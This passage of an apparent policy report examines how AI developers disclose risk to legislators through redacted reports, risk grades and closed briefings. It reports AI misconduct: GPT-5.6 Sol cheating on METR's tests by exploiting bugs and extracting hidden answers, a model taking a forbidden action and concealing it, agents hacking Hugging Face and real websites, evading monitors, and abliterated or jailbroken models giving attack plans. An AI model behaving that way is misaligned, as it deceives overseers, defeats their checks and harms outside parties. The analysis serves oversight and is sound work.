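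The policy sets a useful test for when redaction has gone too far. A report is "significantly redacted" if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not judge whether the conclusion is right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Employees who have read the full text can object if they think the public version is significantly redacted.

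But a significantly redacted report needs an external review only if it also covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review even when none is required, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of policy changes. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

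Published reports differ in how much they tell the public about what was withheld. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 includes an item that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so the public knows that the appendix exists but not what it is about. The August report was more informative about weaknesses in the monitoring of internal models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review, the public version acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents and that there were simple ways to disable it. The specific weaknesses appeared only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. The blogger thought this was reasonable but also a notable gap in transparency. A legislator who read only the public version could still ask when the company would fix the monitoring.

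Outside reviewers see more than public readers do. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and other materials, and the review covers both the redactions and the argument. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version. It also saw a separate document with an internal review of the report, some results of monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions from a staff survey. Public readers cannot tell from the redactions what evidence reviewers saw outside the report.

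### An invented example: 4 successes in 10 runs

Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model can attack a simulated company network. The model completes the attack in 4 of 10 runs with its safeguards off and in none of 10 with them on. The previous model completed it in 1 of 10 runs with safeguards off.

Two of the three assessors judge the residual risk low. The third judges it moderate, because testers using jailbreaks got past the model's request filter in 2 of 50 attempts. The developer adopts the majority view. A government agency has also run its own classified test and lets the developer's cleared staff refer to the result in an annex.

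Each tier could report the finding like this:

| Tier | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Public summary | With safeguards off, the model completed a simulated network attack in 4 of 10 runs; with them on, in none of 10. We judge the remaining risk low, but one of our three assessors judged it moderate. |
| Confidential regulator report | Testers got past the request filter in 2 of 50 attempts, which is why one assessor judged the risk moderate. We will test a stronger filter before release and send you the result by 1 May. |
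| Technical annex | Each run lasted up to eight hours, without human help, on a network with no active defenders. A run counted as a success only if the model reached the final server, and reviewers may inspect the logs at our office. |
| Classified annex | The agency's test gave the result recorded below. It does not change the judgement that the remaining risk is low. |

The public wording contains nothing that would help an attacker, and it includes the most inconvenient fact, the dissent. The regulator learns the reason for the dissent and has a date on which to ask for more. According to the annex, the simulated network had no defenders, which made it easier to attack than a real one. The public might reasonably want to know about this limit of the test too, so the developer should consider moving it up to the summary.

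If the agency's test had shown that the model could break into well-defended banks, the public summary could no longer call the risk low. The developer might write that it had reached no public conclusion, or ask the agency to approve a more general sentence.

### How an accurate summary can mislead

A developer could mislead readers about this test with an accurate statement, such as that the model "succeeded 40% of the time", which sounds more precise than 10 runs allow. The standard 95% confidence interval, a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 12% to 74%. If the model had succeeded in 400 of 1,000 runs, the interval would be about 37% to 43%. A legislator who saw only the percentage could not tell whether it came from 10 runs or 1,000.

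The number of runs also matters for the claim that the danger is growing. The new model succeeded four times and the previous model once. If the two models were equally capable, and the five successes fell at random among the 20 runs, the new model would get at least four of them about 15% of the time. The result is a reason to run more tests before announcing that hacking ability has quadrupled.

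A summary can mislead in either direction if it omits whether the safeguards were on. "The model completed an attack in 4 of 10 runs," measured without the filter, makes the product sound more dangerous than it is in the hands of ordinary users, who would face the filter. "The model failed all 10 attacks," measured with the filter, leaves out what a thief could do with a stolen copy or a customer could do with a good jailbreak. It is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since no successes in 10 runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%. A fair summary gives both results and explains whom each applies to.

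"Our assessors judged the risk low" is the subtlest of the three because it describes the official conclusion correctly. The reader would assume that all the assessors agreed, so a committee would have no reason to call the third assessor.

A summary of a search for incidents needs the same care. When Anthropic reported on its models' intrusions into real websites, it said it had reviewed 141,006 runs. In September, Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and types of evaluation that figure covered. The scope mattered because the first review had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, examined the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found only the same four incidents. "We found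 three incidents" would have been an honest report of the first search, but it would have understated the number of incidents.

### Could someone piece the secret together?

An adversary might combine several versions that are each harmless on their own. In the invented case, suppose the public summary gives the month of the test, the regulator's report mentions a flaw in remote-access software, and someone leaks that page. If only one maker of such software issued an urgent repair that month, the adversary has probably identified the product. A company that files in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels creates more opportunities for this, particularly if each office later releases its own redacted copy. One office might remove the product's type and another the date, so a reader with both copies could recover both details.

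This is a serious objection to having different people write the tiers separately, and one reason to derive every version from a single marked text. Each passage then has one approved general wording, which the developer can use everywhere. Before release, the developer can give someone all the versions outside the classified annex and ask them to reconstruct what is missing. An AI model can help, since an adversary would probably use one too. The developer should also compare the new report with the previous one, because a change in a single sentence may reveal what happened in between.

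Delaying disclosure can also help, because the connection is worth much less to an attacker once the software's maker has repaired the flaw and customers have installed the update. But delay protects trade secrets poorly if the method stays valuable for years, and it doesn't work for a finding that a legislator needs before a vote.

None of this removes the risk entirely, since the author can't know what else an adversary has. It is safer to keep the most dangerous facts, such as the details of a working attack on a power grid, out of circulated documents and let a few readers inspect them in one place. The regulator's report can then state that the evidence exists and who has examined it, so that the people responsible still know about the danger.

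### Could the tiers hide bad news?

The other objection is that companies will put flattering findings in the public version and damaging ones in the annexes. The August 2026 Risk Report gives this worry some support. Anthropic had a Claude model review part of the report and published the model's criticisms, according to The Next Web. The review found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended, when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

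The company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, and its review took only 24 minutes. Still, the generalising step should prevent the kind of criticism it made of the redacted incident. An account such as "during internal use, a model took an action its instructions forbade and concealed it" might have protected the sensitive details while telling the public what kind of event it was.

The same review disclosed that senior people had disagreed before Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Axios reported that the estimate went from "very low" to "low", partly because of the cybersecurity incidents. A reader who saw only the new label would not have known how close the decision was.

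Charnock and colleagues reply that companies have little incentive to mislead, because their public frameworks create a written record that regulators can use against them later. That record may deter outright lies, but it does much less to deter a misleading summary that is technically correct, particularly if nobody with access to the full text checks the summary against it. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may struggle to verify a report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, likewise finds that Risk Reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

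A better defence is a short list of facts that the author may generalise but never drop from any version. For a capability evaluation, these could be the number of runs and successes, whether safeguards were on, the test's most important limitation, and any disagreement about the conclusion. If a fact on the list is classified or too dangerous to publish, the author should note in the summary that it was withheld. A regulator could adopt such a list without seeing any company's secrets, and a legislator could use it to check a two-page summary in a few minutes. A company could still hide a failed test by leaving it out of the full assessment, which a rule about summaries would not cover.

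## How can risk be graded so that overseers can act on it?

A risk grade is a label or number that places a model's capability or risk on a stated scale. Legislators can read a grade quickly, but a single label often combines several measurements that call for different responses. Overseers can act on a grade if it reports these measurements separately and comes with the evidence, the date and the action that follows from it. As of December 2026, the best-known scales come from voluntary company policies, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

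### Four things a grade can measure

A grade can measure what a model can do with its safeguards off (capability), how reliably the safeguards prevent harmful use, the residual risk, or how confident the assessors are in their evidence.

Suppose 100 people a year try to use each of two models for a serious cyberattack. Model A is excellent at hacking and has strong safeguards. Model B has no safeguards but is rarely capable enough to help.

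| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get past the safeguards | 1 in 100 | All 100 |
| Chance that each of them succeeds | 50% | 0.5% |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected attacks if the safeguards stop working | 50 | 0.5 |

Both models lead to one successful attack every two years on average, so they would get the same grade for residual risk, but they call for different responses. With Model A, a regulator should worry most about someone stealing the weights or publishing a reliable jailbreak, because either could multiply the attacks a hundredfold. The regulator should also have outsiders test the filter often. Theft would not change the risk from Model B, but a crude filter that stopped nine people in ten would cut the expected attacks to one every 20 years. The regulator should focus mainly on whether the developer adds such a filter before releasing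 a more capable successor.

Confidence in the estimate also matters. If one of only 100 test attacks on Model A succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 5.4%, which would mean 2.7 successful attacks a year. If 100 of 10,000 succeeded, the observed rate would still be 1%, but the plausible maximum would fall to about 0.6 successful attacks a year, and the regulator would have much less reason to demand more testing.

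Capability and residual risk also change at different times. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. Turning the filters off did not make the models more capable, so a capability grade would have stayed the same, but a residual risk grade that assumed working filters would have been wrong for those exchanges.

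### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades capability as High or Critical in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented means of causing such harm. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025 because they made no difference to its work.

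In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

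Each level triggers an action. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what they should be.

Staff record the test results in a Capabilities Report, and the protections and residual risk in a separate Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Reporting capability separately from residual risk is sensible, but only capability has named levels. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" residual risk, and the framework sets no numerical limit for that risk and no scale for confidence.

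### Grading Astra before the tests were finished

A company can act on a risk grade before it is certain the grade is right, as OpenAI did with its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and experts' opinions.

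OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Many tasks were still on hold on 18 August. A two-week pause in some training overlapped with these measures, but OpenAI linked that pause mainly to its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face.

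A provisional grade puts protections in place while the risk is still uncertain. If OpenAI had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those weeks under weaker controls. A false alarm wastes time and money, but the company can reverse the grade once the tests are complete.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

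The experts tested a well-defended browser and operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI must therefore have relied partly on judgement in choosing a grade, and it chose the more cautious one.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI would at first limit Astra's use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. A legislator would need to hear both the "Critical" rating and the conclusion about safeguards to understand why the company was releasing the model and how much now depended on those safeguards.

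A weakness is that the 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still planning the revision. The company therefore had to decide which safeguards were good enough while preparing to release the model, and outsiders could not compare Astra's protections with a standard written in advance.

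### Anthropic's thresholds and verbal ratings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

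Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, but still restricted the model's help with the riskiest biology research. A reader told only "below CB-2" would not learn about the uncertainty or the restriction.

Two chemistry experts who tested the model thought its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, but another scored it 0 out of 4, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. With so few experts, an average would not be very informative. An overseer would learn more by asking whether the experts had set the model different tasks.

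Anthropic uses words to grade misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts harmfully against its developer's intentions. In February 2026 it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as higher than before but still very low, so the increase did not change the label. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that Claude Fable 5 posed very low risk. Three weeks later, the August Risk Report raised the rating to "low".

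Anthropic made this last change because the hacking incidents had left it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating for the models in the report. It expressed its reduced confidence as an increase in risk. This caution is defensible, and engineers likewise add a safety margin when they are unsure how strong a beam is. But a legislator could easily conclude that the models had become more dangerous, and ask for stronger safeguards when better evidence was the more urgent need.

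A rating can also stay the same when capabilities and safeguards change a great deal. In one test of completing hidden tasks without being caught, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the overall rating at "low", partly because it had started using a stronger model as a monitor. A legislator who saw only the rating could not have learned that the company's safety now depended more on that monitor.

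### Why companies' grades don't compare

OpenAI called Astra Critical in cybersecurity on the same day that Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers. The companies set different thresholds, so the labels don't establish whether Astra was the more dangerous model.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | High: gives beginners meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training |
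| New weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | CB-2: replaces scarce, world-leading experts |
| Cyberattacks | Critical: exploits new flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Tier 2: runs whole operations alone, develops new methods and adapts to keep its access |
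| AI research | Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the usual time for several months | Replaces all research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up progress |

The definitions in the last row can change how a model is graded. Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration is whether AI has made progress twice as fast for a sustained period. OpenAI's measure of speed requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. A model that tripled the pace of research might therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's. OpenAI also uses a different baseline for weapons advice, comparing it with what was available in 2021, before modern chatbots.

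Even if companies used identical definitions, their results would still depend on how they tested. A company that gives its model more time, better tools and no refusals will usually measure more capability than one that tests the ordinary product. OpenAI treats the capability found in any single round of testing as a minimum, since users may later find ways to make the model do more.

Two models with the same grade may not get the same protection either. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, although it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that they could lower their standards together.

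An overseer can compare companies only if one tester runs the same tests on each under the same conditions. The US government's classified benchmark could in principle make this comparison possible for hacking, but few legislators would see the scores or know what threshold makes a product a "covered frontier model".

### One model and three scores

A numerical grade can depend on judgement as much as a verbal one, even though it looks more objective. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model before Astra. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running.

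The difficulty was that Sol often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods instead of solving the problem. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
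|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards the five cheating attempts. Tasks of this length are therefore longer than the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and shorter than it under the other two.

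Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a one-line grade of "11.3 hours" would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A grade of "more than 270 hours" would suggest it could do nearly seven weeks of human work. From either grade alone, a legislator would not learn that the test had failed to produce a usable measurement or that the model had cheated. The cheating may matter more than the score to anyone planning to give the model access to a hospital's computers.

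METR still judged that Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is consistent with METR's view. It places Sol below High for self-improvement, but treats it as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk.

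The cheating is also hard to grade. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's bad behaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. An overseer who watched only the rate of cheating might mistake the drop for progress.

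### How intelligence analysts report uncertainty

US intelligence agencies have long had to tell officials both how likely something is and how good the evidence is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for their analysis, treats these as separate questions. It assigns words to seven ranges of probability, so that "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Analysts state their confidence separately, and may not put it in the same sentence as a probability, because readers confuse the two.

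The CIA's view on the origin of COVID-19 shows why an assessment should state both likelihood and confidence. In January 2025 the agency judged, with low confidence, that the pandemic was more likely to have come from research than from nature. Someone who heard the judgement without the confidence level might have thought the question was nearly settled.

METR's finding on Sol could take the same form: "Sol is very unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Our confidence is moderate, because our main test gave no usable result and we relied partly on the developer's scores." (The labels are illustrative, not METR's.) A legislator who read this would know to ask for a better test before asking for a stronger safeguard.

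AI assessors could not simply copy the scale, though, because its lowest range is 1% to 5%. A 3% chance that a model will help kill thousands of people is alarming, while a chance of 1 in 100,000 might be tolerable. The directive has no term for the smaller figure, so an AI scale needs finer divisions at the bottom. If the evidence is not good enough to choose between them, the assessors should give a range, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50,000", and explain what would narrow it.

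### What secret bank ratings could not do

American bank supervisors have for decades used a more detailed grading system called CAMELS, which stands for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on each component, then give it an overall rating. Serious trouble in one component can outweigh good results elsewhere, because the overall rating is not a simple average. The bank learns its ratings but is not allowed to publish them.

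Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. It failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review the following month.

The review found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. In August 2022 they lowered its management and overall ratings to 3, which is less than satisfactory, and started preparing an enforcement action. The bank failed about seven months later, before they had delivered the action or made a planned cut to the rating that covered interest-rate risk. By then it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks.

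Publishing the ratings might not have saved the bank. A public rating of 3 might have started the run on deposits sooner, and that risk is the main argument for keeping bank ratings secret. The review put much of the blame on the bank's managers and on supervisors who moved slowly. An accurate grade of AI risk would likewise achieve little if the regulator had no deadline for acting on it.

Delay could matter even more for AI. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra Critical on 1 September, so a regulator that took seven months to respond to one grade could receive the next before it had acted. The argument for secrecy is also weaker, because news of a bad grade can destroy a sound bank but does not make an AI model more dangerous, as long as the published grade contains no instructions for an attacker.

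### What a grade should carry

A legislator should receive at least six pieces of information with any grade. The last column compares OpenAI's designation of Astra with this minimum, using the 1 September announcement.

| Item | What the assessor should state | Astra's cyber grade |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | What it measures, how many levels it has and which version applies | Critical, the higher of two capability levels in the Preparedness Framework |
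| Evidence | The main tests, their conditions and who ran them | Tests of building attacks, plus expert-led work on a browser and an operating system |
| Date | When the assessors decided, and when they will look again | 1 September, replacing the provisional grade of 7 August; no review date |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, with the reason | No stated level |
| Dissent | Who disagreed and why, or that nobody did | No mention |
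| Action | What must happen, who must do it and by when | Stronger safeguards in development and at release; limited access to advanced cyber abilities |

OpenAI's announcement did well on scale and evidence. Its silence on dissent is ambiguous, though "No assessor dissented" would have taken only three words.

The table describes only a capability grade. Safeguard strength and residual risk each need the same six items, since Astra's safeguards could fail without any change in its capability. The developer should also reconsider a grade early if models start getting top marks on the tests used to set it, or if the developer discovers that a safeguard has been switched off.

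Companies have the most reason to be vague about the action a risk grade triggers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. But a firm commitment to stop work at a certain level gives a developer a reason to grade its model just below it. That incentive would be weaker if a finding of "cannot rule out" triggered the same protections as a confirmed grade, because the company would have to show that its model was below the threshold before relaxing them.

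## What do legislators learn from closed briefings?

Closed briefings can convince legislators that a danger exists but seldom give them enough evidence to judge its size. The US House Committee on Homeland Security held four private sessions on AI in April and May 2026, where members saw models plan attacks and find flaws in software. Attendees who spoke to reporters did not say how often the models succeeded or how well any safeguards worked.

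### Jailbroken models, 22 April

The presenters at the first session came from NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the Department of Homeland Security supports. The session was closed to the public but open to every House member, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). The committee called it bipartisan, though all the members named in the two accounts are Republicans. The session was apparently unclassified, since the researchers shared some findings with reporters and members freely described what they had seen.

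Members typed their own requests into "abliterated" models, whose refusal mechanism has been disabled. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. In the research given to reporters, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

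Members learned that such models are easy to obtain and will answer almost anything, but not whether the answers were correct. Representative Gabe Evans said that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but a model can confidently give a wrong answer, and few members could tell it from a correct one. The presenters also concealed the models' names, which avoided advertising them but left members unable to ask the developers about them.

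### Two classified staff briefings, 23 April

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff the next day, in separate classified sessions. The Axios article *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that the sessions covered the companies' new models, the consequences for critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. It is not publicly known which staff attended or whether either company brought test results.

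A company's own test results normally aren't classified, so the sessions may have been classified because they included government information, perhaps about the Chinese copying. Staff are a good audience for technical material because they have more time for it than members do, but they don't vote and can't share classified details with colleagues who lack clearances.

### Anthropic's Mythos demonstration, 13 May

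Three weeks later, Anthropic demonstrated Claude Mythos Preview to the members themselves. Logan Graham, from the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, led the session with a colleague from its national security policy team, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Garbarino and the Democrats Lou Correa and James Walkinshaw attended. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, missed it, as did the cybersecurity subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez. Ramirez's staff planned to tell her about it.

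Anthropic showed the model finding flaws in software and reasoning about them. Correa said the presenters had used it to show "how to break into my bank account" (Nickel and Miller, *New era of cyber threats*, 2026). Members asked which agencies were using the model and whether Anthropic's legal dispute with the Defense Department was getting in the way (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). They also discussed safeguards and the danger to poorly funded water systems.

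Garbarino left the briefing wanting CISA, the government's civilian cyber agency, to use Mythos to check federal networks. That may well be good policy, but Anthropic had just shown its product to people who influence what the government buys. A demonstration of a dangerous ability can also be a sales demonstration, and a committee should keep this in mind when deciding what to ask.

The session was closed but not classified, and the committee's Democrats asked for a classified one. It is unclear whether they got it. The two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had already heard about Mythos from the head of the NSA, and one of them, Mark Warner, declined to give details.

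Ogles's subcommittee held a public hearing on 4 June with witnesses from Google, a security start-up, a civil liberties group and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the forum, but neither sent its own witness. In July, members took part in a closed war game in which China had AI as capable as Mythos. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) also lists an investigation into Chinese models among the committee's activities, but no request for Anthropic's or OpenAI's test results. The subcommittee scheduled another public hearing for 10 December, with no witnesses from frontier developers (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Not If, But When*).

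### Altman's meetings in July

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met senators on 29 July, soon after the company disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned the visit partly to preview its next models and their effects on work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Constantin's *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (2026) reported that Altman would brief the administration on a model that had solved an 80-year-old maths problem and hacked Hugging Face.

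Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and expected to meet Warner, according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) adds Senator Jon Husted. He met the senators individually and in private, and nothing suggests that the meetings were classified. Altman said they had discussed the hack "a little bit", but what he told them about the new models is not public. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems, he answered, "I mean there could be, yeah," according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*.

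### Why a demonstration is not an assessment

A demonstration proves that something can happen, but a risk assessment also has to estimate how often it happens, under what conditions, whether it was possible with earlier models, and how reliably the safeguards prevent it.

Suppose a model breaks into a test system in 5% of attempts. A presenter who records 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to show the committee. That recording could look the same as one from a model that succeeds 95% of the time. A live demonstration like Anthropic's is harder to cherry-pick, because a model that usually fails would probably fail in front of the committee. But the presenter can still choose the one task that the model nearly always completes.

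Members could have learned more about the size of the danger from the British AI Security Institute's published test of Mythos Preview. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and that the test had no active defenders, an important limitation.

A demonstration also gives legislators nothing to compare the model with. Walkinshaw concluded from the May session that "we have entered a new era of cyber threats". At the June hearing, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, said that the new abilities had followed a trend for nearly two years and that policymakers had been slow to notice. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) notes that researchers using the leading models of spring 2025 had found 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and that a Google system had found about 20 by that August. It also cites a forecast that the best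 score on a programming test would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos later scored 93%.

Meserole's organisation represents the developers, who have a reason to make their products seem unsurprising. Programming is also not the same as hacking. Still, a committee with these figures could ask where the trend would lead in a year.

A company doesn't control the content of a briefing by an outside presenter, but whoever chooses the presenter still influences what legislators hear. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). The announced subject was the "extraordinary dangers" of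 AI (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Hinton and Tegmark are both known for warning about those dangers, so senators would have needed another session to hear from a well-informed sceptic.

### The surveillance briefings after 2001

The best-documented case of a few legislators hearing a secret without expert help is the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the agency intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States. Few members of Congress knew about the programme until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

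On 17 July 2003, administration officials discussed the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance program with the leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. He said that because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms as a record of his objection.

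The administration argued that al-Qaeda would change how it communicated if the programme leaked. Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general when the story broke, added that asking Congress to amend the surveillance law would probably have exposed the programme. These were serious reasons for telling few people, but they did much less to justify refusing Rockefeller one cleared lawyer and one cleared engineer. The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2006 that limiting notice to so few members appeared inconsistent with the law, because the programme looked like intelligence collection rather than covert action.

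The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, was unsympathetic. He recalled Rockefeller supporting the programme in their briefings, and pointed out that a senator has considerable power to press the executive branch. Rockefeller could have done more than write a letter, but he could not have told the public what worried him without revealing the secret.

Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that the White House had relied on a single Justice Department lawyer for its early legal opinions, and that his successors had found serious flaws in them. Most of the intelligence officials they interviewed struggled to name a counterterrorism success to which the programme had directly contributed. A lawyer advising Rockefeller could have asked to read the opinions, and an engineer could have asked how many of the programme's leads had been useful.

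The NSA had given about 49 briefings to members and staff by January 2007, but only 17 came before the newspaper's story. Michael Hayden, who had run the agency, told the inspectors that no member had ever suggested stopping the programme. Members who don't fully understand a programme are unlikely to suggest stopping it, so an agency can easily mistake their silence for approval.

### Are people more candid in private?

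The main argument for closed sessions is that people speak more freely in them. A company can show a working attack that would be dangerous to broadcast, an official can admit a mistake, and a legislator can ask a basic question without looking foolish on television. Before the July war game, the organisers asked reporters to leave for this reason.

The argument about dangerous material is sound, because a live search for software flaws could easily give attackers something useful. But Graham had testified at a public hearing of two of the committee's subcommittees in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), so Anthropic could discuss the general risks in the open.

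There is less evidence that closed sessions produce frank admissions. At least two of Anthropic's four known intrusions into real websites happened before the May demonstration, but the company did not discover them until the summer, so even a candid presenter could not have told the committee about them. Members would have had to ask how Anthropic searched for such incidents and how much it had searched so far.

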